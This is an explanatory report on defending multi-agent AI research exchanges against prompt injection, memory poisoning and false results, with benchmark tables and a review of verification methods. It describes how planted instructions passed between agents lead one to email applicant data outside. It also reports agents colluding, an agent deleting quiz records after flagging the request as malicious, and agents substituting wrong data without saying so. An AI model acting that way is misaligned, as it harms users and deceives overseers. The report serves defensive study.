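CaMeL protects a single agent, but research systems often have several. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team of three agents that each ran CaMeL. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked the orchestrator agent to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The database agent returned the text as data, and the orchestrator handled it as data too, but the orchestrator's program then inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its planner treated the planted instruction as part of a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

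All three agents worked as designed. The failure came from passing instructions and data between agents in one piece of text. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed it with multi-CaMeL, which splits every request into a message that the receiving planner reads and a set of variables that it can use but not see. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output.

The table shows attack success on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacks per model and setting:

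| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Using CaMeL in each agent already provided nearly all the protection, although every attack that still succeeded crossed between agents in the way described above. The benchmark can't show whether GPT-5.5 needs this protection, since none of these attacks succeeded against it even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues also switched off the policies on data, so the figures measure only the effect of separating instructions from data.

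A second benchmark measured usefulness, with an orchestrator and four specialist agents looking after industrial equipment. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one further point for those two models.

Some of the failures would matter to a laboratory even without an attacker. When a specialist agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a similar machine or a nearby period. The orchestrator had written its program in advance, so the program continued with the wrong data. If B asked for measurements at 25 °C and received some taken at 40 °C, it could publish a false result.

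Multi-CaMeL works for a hierarchy with one user at the top, but an exchange has no such hierarchy. Laboratory C's agent has no reason to trust B's planner, and both may read from a shared memory that anyone can write to. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave that case for future work, but they suggest that text shouldn't become more trusted just because it has passed from one agent to another. C should therefore treat B's summary of A's paper as no more trustworthy than A's paper.

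### What may enter lasting memory

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* proposes RTW-A, a defence against attacks stored in an agent's files. In these attacks, the agent saves tainted text, reloads it, and then takes a risky action, such as messaging other agents. RTW-A interrupts this sequence at different points for different kinds of file.

Files that define the agent's identity and rules can't change while the agent is running. The agent may write to ordinary working files, but the software won't load a tainted file into the model's input while the agent still has risky tools. If the agent has to read something new from outside, such as A's paper, the software then blocks risky actions or asks for approval.

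Long-term memory has two stores. Summaries, tool outputs and the agent's own notes go into a candidate store, which the software never loads automatically. A candidate c moves to the trusted store only if it passes five checks:

Promote(c) = 1 ⇔ Schema(c) ∧ SourceAllowed(c) ∧ ScopeAllowed(c) ∧ Auth(c) ≤ A_max ∧ TTL(c) ≤ T_max

The model can propose a record but can't promote it. The record must fit a fixed format, come from a permitted source and apply only where it should. Its influence on the agent and its lifetime must stay below set limits.

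B might allow records that contain an additive, a metric, a value, a source and an expiry date. An instruction to apply A's correction to all future data would fail the format check, because the format has no place for standing instructions. The false 91% would pass if A were a permitted source. Each piece of a split attack like the one Gao and colleagues tested, where records do harm only in combination, would also pass.

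*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* includes a proof that no attacker's text can complete the chain from tainted file to risky action. It has four main assumptions:

- every relevant read and every risky action goes through the controlling software;
- the labels on files survive from one session to the next;
- the system can tell clean files from outside ones at the start;
- only something other than the model can remove a taint label.

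An agent with direct access to its file system would break the first assumption.

The paper describes its experiments in less detail than its proof. The defence blocked every attack chain the researchers demonstrated, but they tested it on only one of their three agent frameworks and didn't report the number of attacks or how much delay the defence caused. They say it didn't disrupt ordinary work. It might disrupt research more, because anything an agent writes after reading a stranger's paper counts as tainted. For example, B's agent couldn't load its notes on A's paper into a session with its full set of tools the next day until something outside the model had cleared them.

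*Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) proposes a different check for agents that learn from experience. After a task, the agent submits an account of the steps it followed, and a verifier saves the account only if it matches the system's logs. The verifier is ordinary software, so an attacker can't change its decision with persuasive text. A match shows that the agent did what it reported, but the steps may still have been bad. The paper argues for the design but doesn't test it.

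### Four layers in a six-agent system

Few laboratories will rebuild their agents around CaMeL, but they can add defences to an existing team of agents. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* tested four such defences. Signed messages carry a cryptographic signature and a record of who contributed to them. Sanitising checks the format and length of every message between agents and uses a small classifier to look for instructions. Role limits give each agent only the tools its job requires. Anomaly detection looks for unusual patterns in who messages whom.

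The six agents analysed financial documents. The researchers tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 versions of each. The table shows the success rates by where the attack entered:

| Defence | User input | Documents and tools | Messages between agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules in prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| With signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| With sanitising | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
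| With role limits | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| With anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The column for documents and tools most closely matches an agent reading from an exchange. Signatures made no difference there, because a signature shows who sent a message, not whether it is safe. It's unclear why they worked so well between agents, since a hijacked agent can sign its own messages. Sanitising helped most with documents, but its classifier checks whether text looks like an instruction, and attackers learn to pass that kind of test. Role limits would still hold if attackers got past the classifier. In these tests, no agent used a tool outside its role once the limits were in place.

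These results are weak evidence about current systems. The models tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) are old, and the attacks weren't adapted to the finished defences. The reported overall rate of 4.2% also doesn't match the table, whose bottom row averages about 3.2% when weighted by the number of attack types. The defences added only 4.7% to the running time and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless messages.

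### What containment verification proves

All these designs depend on the software around the model working correctly. Moon and Varshney set out to prove that it does for PocketFlow, a small open-source framework for building agents. Their proof covers its dispatch loop, which carries out each action the model chooses.

The model can choose among four kinds of action, and the proof allows for any of them at any time, with any details. Whatever the model returns, the loop reads files only inside one folder, calls only tools on an approved list and stops after a set number of steps. The proof therefore holds equally for a hijacked model, a badly trained one or a much more capable one.

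The proof's most important assumption is that the agent can affect the outside world only through the dispatch loop. If the agent can reach the network some other way, the proof doesn't cover what it does through that route. The proof also doesn't cover flaws in Python, the operating system or the hardware, so Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified loop inside a sandbox.

The guarantee is weaker when the approved actions are broader. If one approved tool runs any command the model writes, the proof shows only that the agent used an approved tool. This is a serious limit for research agents, which constantly write and run new code. The proof also doesn't cover whether results are true, so a verified loop would pass on the false 91% just as it would the real 81%.

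A proof can also succeed without protecting anything. Moon and Varshney used language models to write the formal rules and tested the method on two example programs. One rule applied to a field that the program never filled in, so the rule was always true, and it still passed all three of their automatic quality checks. Someone who understands the program therefore still has to read the rules.

### Can research do without free reading?

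Typed records suit results that B already knows how to ask for. But the most useful sentence in A's paper may be a remark that some cells swelled in warm weather, which no form would have a field for. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge a similar loss in their safest design for a programming agent, which shows the agent the names of functions in strangers' code but no explanations or examples. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of CaMeL's failed tasks to plans written before the agent had seen any data. The loss could be larger in research, where the last result usually determines the next step.

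None of these studies measured how much benefit is lost when agents read typed records instead of whole papers. The gains in AgentRxiv came from agents reading whole papers, so repeating that experiment with typed records would show how much of the gain remains.

Better forms can recover some of the lost information. Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent can't read the bug reports, but it gets the file, the line number and the type of bug, which is often enough to start work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest asking a model to propose useful categories before it reads anything untrusted. B could do this for each new topic, although the form would still miss unexpected findings.

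B could also let an agent read everything if the agent gives up its tools first. Dongol (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a version of this in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*. The proof compares an agent with an ideal one that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text, and counts as a leak only what the ideal agent wouldn't have revealed. Injections cause no such leak if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the system permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use.

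When the agent loses its messaging tool is critical. Suppose B's agent reads A's paper, then opens B's unpublished data, and only then loses the tool. An injection in the paper can make the agent send the data before the tool is removed. Removing it just before the agent opens the data is still too late, because the agent may already have secrets in memory from an earlier session, and the injection can make it send those.

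The theorem assumes a plan fixed in advance and injections that each trigger a single tool call, at moments that don't depend on the secrets. It covers only leaks, not injections that waste instrument time, and it doesn't extend to several agents. Within those limits, B could have one agent read papers freely and write ideas for a person, while a separate agent with tools works only from typed records. The person would then have to notice the swollen cells, which may be manageable for a few papers a day but not for everything on a busy exchange.

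Garby and colleagues offer a more flexible option called endorsement, a line in the plan that marks a specific piece of untrusted data as trusted. Anyone reviewing the plan can see which data has been endorsed and where. Their agent, Randori, completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Without endorsement, Randori completed noticeably fewer tasks.

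In both successful attacks, the agent's task was to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues report that an attack of the same kind succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, and that CaMeL's developers placed it outside their threat model. In another task, the agent had to follow a file's instructions precisely. CaMeL without policies wrote a program that carried out whatever instructions the file contained, and two attacks succeeded.

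Replicating an experiment is a task of this kind, because when B asks its agent to repeat A's procedure, the agent is supposed to do what a stranger wrote. Labels can't separate the real steps from one the attacker added, because they all come from the same source and B asked for all of them. B can still have the reader turn the procedure into typed steps, and have ordinary software check each temperature, quantity and chemical against limits set by a person. That would stop a dangerous step, but an attacker could add a harmless-looking one that ruins the measurement.

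## How can a shared result be checked, traced and recalled?

Containment limits what laboratory A's package can do to laboratory B. But the false 91% passes through all of those designs and can come out again under B's name, so somebody has to check the number itself. The available checks establish quite different things:

| Check | What it establishes | Would it catch the false 91%? |
|---|---|---|
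| Signature | Who submitted the package, and that nothing in it has changed since | Only if somebody altered the table after A signed it |
| Re-execution | A's code gives the reported number from A's data | No, because the altered table gives 91 every time |
| Replication on new data | The claim holds for cells that A never touched | Probably, after weeks of testing |
| Formal proof check | A precisely stated theorem follows from stated axioms | It doesn't apply to a measurement |

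Checking that a package has a valid signature and that its code runs does not test whether the additive works. A package that passes both checks still looks verified, and an exchange might well label it that way.

### Signed bundles in ClawXiv

*ClawXiv* (Kornai, 2026) describes an archive for papers that people and AI systems write together. Authors publish bundles that contain the source files, figures, data and a manifest listing every file with its hash. The author signs the manifest with a private key that never leaves the author's machine, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The bundle's address is calculated from its contents, so changing one digit in a table produces a different address. A reader can therefore download the bundle from any server without trusting whoever runs it.

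This would stop an attacker who edits A's package after A posts it to the exchange, but not one who works at A or who changes the data before A's agent packages it.

ClawXiv's software checks that the bundle is complete, that the signature matches and that the paper compiles into a PDF, which doesn't involve running the experiments. It also has a narrow rule against child abuse images. Kornai leaves scientific quality to authors and readers, and lists policing truth among the things ClawXiv won't do.

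Readers also learn little about an unknown signer from the signature, since anyone can create a new key and identity checks are optional. AI co-authors are even harder to identify, because current models can't reliably keep a secret key from one session to the next. ClawXiv therefore uses a new key for each document, which the signer discards after use, and a note naming the model. Anyone could write such a note, and Kornai calls it a best-effort attestation. In practice, the person who holds the human author's key is responsible. A planned format would record the AI's draft and each human edit as separate layers, so that signing the whole document would mean approval rather than authorship.

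Kornai's threat model for ClawXiv includes fake nodes, poisoned metadata and floods of junk. To limit junk, an established author would have to vouch for each new bundle, or the newcomer's computer would have to use about an hour of processor time to solve a puzzle. Neither measure looks strong, because one accepted account could vouch for many others, and a 64-core machine could solve the puzzle for about 1,500 bundles a day. The signing and packaging tools exist, but the two defences against junk are still only planned, and Kornai reports no test of ClawXiv under attack.

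### Running the code again

To repeat a computation, B needs the code, the data, the software versions and the random seeds, which are the starting numbers for any random steps in the program. Some research agents now check their own code by running it. *AutoResearch* (Kumar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs generated code in a sandbox, repairs it when it fails, and checks whether the cited sources support the claims. The system, which is unrelated to Karpathy's program of the same name, produced working code and valid citations more often than comparable systems. Such checks make honest work more reliable, but a reader on an exchange must still trust the author that they took place. A program that runs without errors may also be wrong, as AgentRxiv's developers found when code repair replaced an algorithm with a placeholder.

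Re-running the code with the author's seed can't show whether the reported score came from a lucky seed. If A's agent tried 200 seeds and reported the best, a re-run with that seed gives exactly the reported score. B should also run the code with new seeds and check whether the score is similar.

Repeating an agent's own decisions is less precise. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) compared repeated outputs from nine models and found that their consistency varied 5.8-fold. If A's agent sorted microscope images by its own judgment, an honest repeat may sort some of them differently. The exchange then has to allow some disagreement, which an attacker can exploit.

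### How much does a spot check catch?

Re-running everything would use up much of the computing that sharing saves, so an exchange might re-run 10% of submissions, chosen at random. Suppose a contributor posts 20 false results, all of a kind that a re-run would expose. The chance that the exchange catches at least one is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

On average, though, the exchange re-runs only two of the 20. The other 18 stay where they are, and other agents build on them.

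An exchange that re-runs everything from an account after catching one false result has an 88% chance of finding all 20 false results posted from that account. An attacker with Sybil identities can avoid this by posting each false result from a different account. The exchange still catches two on average, but the other 18 belong to accounts with clean records.

Penalties have the same problem. Suppose an attacker gains g if a false result survives and loses L if the exchange catches it. If the exchange catches 10% of false results, the attacker gains on average from posting one whenever 0.9g is greater than 0.1L, so the penalty has to be more than nine times the gain to deter them. Where new accounts are free, L is close to zero.

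Spot checks can also help B decide how far to trust an established contributor. If a share ε of the contributor's results were false, n random re-runs would all pass with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a small number α gives the largest share that n clean re-runs leave plausible:

ε = 1 − α^(1/n).

With α = 0.05, B needs 59 re-runs without a failure to conclude that no more than about 5% of the results are false. Zhou derives a bound of the same form for agents whose outputs a verifier replays. A bound of this form assumes that past results are a fair sample of future ones, so an attacker can post 59 honest results to earn B's trust and then post a false one.

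Re-running selected results seems better than re-running a random sample. In Agora, about 14% of contributions set a new record. If the runs were of similar length, re-running every record would have taken only slightly more computing time than re-running a random 10% of contributions, and it would have covered the results that other workers were most likely to build on. The re-runs would have to happen within hours, before others built on the records.

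### Evidence from outside tools in ClawdLab

ClawdLab, from the team behind beach.science, bases acceptance on evidence from outside tools. Its agents belong to laboratories and have fixed roles. A scout can only review literature, an analyst can only do analysis and research, a critic can only criticise, and a synthesizer combines the findings. A principal investigator, also an agent, manages the research plan and can do any of these tasks.

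Any member can file a critique of finished work, and the laboratory must resolve it before a vote. Only the principal investigator can start the vote, which requires a quorum and a strict majority.

The evidence comes from services such as literature search and data analysis, which agents can reach through the platform's server. The server holds the passwords and stores every request and result, so an analyst who claims to have run a calculation this way should have a matching record there. The principal investigator then checks the work with a tool suited to the question, such as a structure-prediction service for a protein or a proof checker for a theorem.

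Weidener and colleagues argue that this design resists Sybil attacks without any special defence. Extra accounts can only do more work, since they can't start a vote, and work is judged by its evidence rather than its number of supporters. They see the main remaining danger as a principal investigator who accepts work without evidence, which anyone could spot in the public log.

This argument seems too optimistic. Fake members could stall good work by filing one critique after another, or vote it down. An attacker can also try to mislead or hijack an honest principal investigator. The platform's software enforces the roles and voting rules, but the principal investigator judges whether the evidence supports the claim. Outside tools also differ in what they prove. A proof checker can settle a theorem, while a structure-prediction service returns another model's estimate.

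Nobody has reported testing ClawdLab under attack. When Weidener and colleagues described it in early 2026, only the developers' own agents were using it. The developers planned to add signed claims, a prompt injection filter and monitoring for suspicious voting before letting outside agents join. Their worked example, on errors in protein databases, consisted of literature reviews and a summary of them, with no critique or recalculation.

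### A proof that readers don't have to take on trust

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. The proof is 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to referee by reading. It is written in Lean, a language with a program called the kernel that checks every step against fixed rules of logic. Whoever wrote the proof, the kernel rejects it if any step doesn't follow.

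The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. The volunteers had four questions to answer:

1. **Is the formal statement right?** It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same raw proof.
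3. **Does it prove that statement?** The community wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The checkers worked on an exported copy, which lists the proof's steps but contains no executable code. Malicious code in the 17 million lines could have attacked the computer that compiled them, but it couldn't interfere with a checker on another machine.

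*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the run times of two independent checkers on the day of release. Nanoda took just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. Anyone with about 50 GB of memory can repeat the con-leche check.

Older versions of two checkers stopped without a verdict because they didn't support one of the proof's constructions. An exchange that automates such checks needs a separate "unable to check" label, since counting these cases as failures would reject sound proofs, and counting them as passes would let attackers get false proofs accepted by using unsupported constructions.

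Formal proofs used to take too much work to demand from contributors. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI took 11 days to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. An exchange for mathematics could now plausibly require a formal proof with each claimed theorem.

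### What readers of a proof still have to trust

The kernel checks the proof, not whether the statement means what people think it means. For the Riemann hypothesis, the formal statement is short:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

An expert can read this and the definition of ζ behind it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of how such a statement can go wrong. A natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is to state that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. No valid proof of it can exist, so this mistake does little harm. An attacker would want a mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove. For example, if no object fits a definition, any claim about "every such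 object" is trivially true.

Some statements are much harder to inspect. The company Axiom's system proved a statement about the classification of finite simple groups. That statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, most of them outside Mathlib. As of 12 November, Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

A paper can also come with valid Lean code that proves something other than its main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but an agent that took the presence of Lean code as verification would have been wrong in about 13% of cases. The matching done for the Riemann hypothesis would catch this if someone first wrote the intended statement independently of the author.

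The written explanation needs separate checking. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out that an AI translating a proof into Lean may change the argument until it compiles. They report that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, doesn't correspond to the written proof it accompanies. A formal theorem can be correct even if the written proof is wrong. But B's agent may want to reuse the method as well as the result, and would probably learn the method from the written proof.

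Axioms are easier to inspect because Lean can list every one that a theorem uses. This check matters because an attacker who could add an axiom could prove anything. For the Riemann hypothesis, the list contained only Lean's three standard axioms. Readers still have to accept those three, as they do for most work in Mathlib.

The checkers can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, another checker, both accepted it. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, and Lean's developers fixed the other within an hour of the report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because it copied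 that part of the kernel's design. Independent checkers can share mistakes, much as panels of AI reviewers do.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that independent checkers are worthwhile. He knew of no case of one catching a false proof that got past a kernel, and compares them to a spare car that breaks down along with the first. De Moura's account, two days later, gives some evidence that they are worthwhile. An AI specialised in cybersecurity found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. The mistakes were found by a deliberate search, not through false proofs in circulation, but an attacker would search in the same way.

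Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with proofs of their own. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which has a proof that it can't accept a contradiction. Claude wrote con-leche under close supervision from Joachim Breitner. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so the reasoning is slightly circular. Bugs in the compiler or the software con-leche runs on could still affect its results. A second version, con-ron, is written in Rust, so one such bug is unlikely to affect both. Both checkers accepted the Riemann proof.

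As of *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. On an open exchange, somebody might ask an agent to do this.

### Why a measurement is different

None of these tools can check A's battery table. A proof contains everything a reader needs to verify it, but the table only records what happened in A's laboratory. To trust the table, B has to believe that A tested the cells described in it, that the instrument was accurate and that nobody changed the numbers.

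Repeating the measurement is also slow. At two hours per charge-discharge cycle, 500 cycles take about six weeks, whereas checking the Riemann proof takes minutes. The result is also less conclusive. If B's cells keep 83% of their capacity, A may have lied, or the two laboratories may have used different batches of electrolyte. B would need results from several cells, and preferably from a third laboratory, before accusing A of lying.

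Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, recommend recording provenance as an instrument captures the data. If the instrument signed each file when recording it, later changes to the table would be easy to detect, but the signature would not show that somebody had put a different cell in the holder.

A claim can be wrong even when the measurements behind it are honestly reported. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe a correction to a prominent result in autonomous materials discovery. Compounds presented as novel turned out to be new only to the prediction system, and one had leaked into the results from the training data. Somebody had to compare the compounds with what chemists already knew to find out whether they were new to science, because re-running the analysis wouldn't have settled that.

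### How often does anyone check?

Independent checks are still rare. Ding and colleagues call this the verification gap in their survey, which found that most research systems release code but few release seeds or traces. Only 38% of the 24 systems surveyed reported any method for checking that a result was new. Nine systems ran the full cycle of experiment and revision on their own. Seven of these only re-ran code mechanically, and one relied on its developers' claim of success. Only the ninth, which predates language-model agents, had its results validated by outside measurement.

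These figures come from a small sample, and the people who classified the systems agreed less about novelty checks and autonomy than about released files. The figures also cover only what developers disclosed, so they may miss some private checks, though an exchange's readers can't rely on checks they can't see.

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for laboratory science in their July 2026 roadmap. They describe several hypotheses from AI systems that experiments later confirmed, including designs for small antibodies against the COVID-19 virus, but people ran the physical experiments in every case. They found no verified example of an agent making a genuinely new discovery and confirming it experimentally without help. They mainly argue that producing candidate discoveries has become easier than verifying them.

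Mathematics now looks like an exception, at least for theorems with short, well-understood statements. Having agents check most other results would not close the gap by itself. The roadmap notes that agents scored below random guessing in some settings on reproducibility benchmarks. Newer models may do better, but the exchange would still need a source of new measurements.

### Finding everything built on a false result

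If a check takes six weeks, other agents will have used the result long before it ends. Suppose three later contributions reuse A's false figure, and three more reuse each of those. After four generations, the number of descendants is

3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120.

If each generation takes six hours, this takes one day. Deleting A's package then removes only one of the 121 contributions. To recall the rest, the exchange must find the package's descendants, warn their owners and work out which conclusions still hold.

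Tracing and recalling a shared result depends on dependency records, in which each contribution names the exact versions of the results it used. Content-based addresses like ClawXiv's would help, since each identifies one exact version of a package. The record should also say whether the contribution used the figure, the code or just the idea, because a citation alone doesn't show this. If a figure is wrong, a paper that used it in a calculation needs correcting, but one that only mentions the work in its introduction doesn't.

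Missing links cause disproportionate damage, because each one hides everything below it. If contributors record each link with probability r, the expected number of descendants that a search can reach is

3r + 9r² + 27r³ + 81r⁴.

The search finds about 83 of the 120 at r = 0.9, but only about 55 at r = 0.8. Software that records everything an agent retrieves would probably miss fewer links than an agent that lists its own sources, but it would also list many papers that didn't affect the result.

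Zhou proposes records that would support this kind of tracing. Each interaction between agents produces a signed entry with hashes of its input and output. Each entry also contains the hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove or rewrite an entry in the middle without detection. After an attack, an investigator can follow the entries back to the point where poisoned content entered. In tests with 5 to 20 agents, keeping these records and making the related checks added less than 0.02% to the running time.

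Those tests traced attacks back to their source, but a recall has to go forward from the source to everything that used it. The same entries could serve for both if the exchange indexed them in both directions, though Zhou's experiments don't cover recall. The entries also prove only what agents recorded. A laboratory can leave out a source, and an agent can pass on a figure through a channel that keeps no records. Zhou also proves that when agents' work is verified by replaying it, one unverifiable agent in the middle of a chain breaks the verification for every agent after it.

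The exchange can check the 120 descendants without repeating all 120 studies. It can start with the three contributions that used A's figure directly and recalculate them with the corrected value. Each of the three heads a branch of 40 contributions, including itself. If two of the three conclusions still hold, the 80 contributions in their branches are safe from this particular error, and only the third branch needs further work. Real dependencies overlap more than this, so a contribution is safe only if every route back to A's figure has passed the check.

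An attacker could also abuse recalls, since getting one of A's sound results withdrawn would cast doubt on 120 other contributions. A recall notice should therefore come with evidence that others can check, as should a report of a failed replication. Until someone has checked the evidence, the exchange could mark the descendants as under review and leave them readable.

The withdrawal notice also has to reach copies outside the exchange. Kornai acknowledges that ClawXiv can't guarantee deletion once many servers hold a bundle, so readers would have to check for a notice before using a copy. Agents' private memories are harder to reach, because an agent that saved the 91% figure without the package's address can't match it to the notice.

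## How should containment be tested, and what have tests shown?

Nobody can test the claim that an exchange is "protected against prompt injection". It could be true only because the agents have no tools worth hijacking, or because the attacker gives up after one try. Laboratory B could make a more precise claim:

B's agent can search the exchange, read papers, run code in a sandbox and request instrument time. It holds no passwords and can't open unpublished data. Its machine can connect only to the exchange. If attackers know all this and revise an attack 250 times based on how the agent reacts, fewer than 1% of them will get an instrument booking that no person approved.

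A test can disprove a containment claim that states the tools, permissions, network access, attacker and permitted failure rate. The claim should also specify the software around the model, which can affect the results. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.2 in two agent frameworks. Third-party attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time in OpenAI's Agents SDK and 35.6% in OpenClaw. Results also depend on where the attacker can write. With GPT-5.4, attacks hidden in the agent's skills (files of reusable instructions) succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 22.2% for attacks in emails, web pages and other outside material.

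The test needs containment too, since a network that everyone believes is closed may be open. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) recommends listing the agent's tools, credentials and routes out of the network, and trying those routes before the test begins. Testers should also keep network logs and transcripts, and decide in advance who can pause the test and who must be told if something escapes.

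### What attack success rate leaves out

Attack success rate usually describes what happened to one system in one run. An exchange's operators also need to know how far the damage went and what the defence cost:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Spread per compromised agent | Average number of other agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise |
| Time to detection | Hours from posting to the first alert that somebody acts on |
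| Share of descendants recalled | Contributions and saved memories that the recall reached, divided by all those that used the bad result |
| Honest contributions wrongly blocked | Honest contributions blocked, divided by all honest contributions |
| Research performance lost | Share of the benefit of sharing that disappears when containment is on |

Testers can calculate the first three only if they planted the attack themselves and recorded everything agents did with it. They should also report undetected attacks separately. If an exchange detects nine attacks within an hour and misses the tenth entirely, an average over those nine looks excellent.

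For the last measure, let S be the agents' score on a research task. The loss is

L = (S_open − S_contained) / (S_open − S_alone).

In AgentRxiv, agents scored 78.2% when they shared papers and at most 73.8% when they didn't. If agents using a contained version of that server scored 76.0%, containment would have removed half the benefit of sharing (2.2 of the 4.4 points).

An agent can score well on a security test by giving up on its tasks if the test ignores usefulness. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to copy safe behaviour. In one version, no attack they tried succeeded more than 15% of the time, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 40% to 15%. *PIPETTE* therefore measures task completion both with and without an attack. *Share-Borne AI Virus* already measured spread, but the recall measure and the formula for lost research performance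 are new proposals.

### TAMAS: attacks on teams of agents

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on teams of four agents working in education, law, finance, healthcare or news. The benchmark has 300 attack cases, ten for each of six attacks in each field, plus 100 harmless tasks. The teams either worked under a central orchestrator, took turns in a fixed order, or let the current agent choose which colleague would take over. The table averages the results of ten models in AutoGen, one of the two frameworks the researchers used.

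| Attack | Orchestrator | Fixed order | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction added to the user's request | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| False claim that the request comes from someone in authority | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Malicious instruction in material the agents read | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| One agent produces false or senseless output | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Several agents collude | 4% | 13% | 3% |
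| Two agents contradict each other on purpose | 10% | 23% | 14% |

The third row is the most relevant to an exchange, where strangers write the material but not the user's request. The orchestrator roughly halved the success rate of these attacks, but an attacker who takes over the orchestrator controls the whole team.

The low rates for collusion aren't evidence of a good defence, because under the orchestrator none of the ten models refused in any collusion case. They tried every time and succeeded in only a few cases, sometimes failing because one colluding agent did its part and another didn't. The models tested are old, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and more capable agents might succeed. In another case, an agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious and then deleted them, so an alert should count as detection only if somebody acts on it.

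TAMAS also combines a safety score (S) and the percentage of harmless tasks completed (P) into one score. The published values match 2SP/(S + P), which is low whenever S or P is low. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, working in a fixed order, had a fairly good safety score of 54 but completed only 17% of harmless tasks, so its combined score was 26.

### DecodingTrust-Agent's research tasks

Chen and colleagues' platform, released in May 2026, simulates more than 50 services across 14 fields, including research. Its harmless research tasks include finding related papers, citing them correctly and uploading a paper to an imitation preprint server. In another 125 tasks, the user makes a harmless request while a third party tries to redirect the agent towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm.

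An automated attacker created the attacks, with up to ten rounds to get each one to work on a surrogate agent running GPT-5.1. The researchers then used the best attacks unchanged on other agents, and software checked what each agent had actually done in the simulated services.

| Model and framework | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless research tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenClaw | 17.3% | 96.0% |
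| GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI Agents SDK | 17.3% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google ADK | 16.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agents SDK | 14.2% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.5, OpenClaw | 4.4% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 1.5% | 96.0% |
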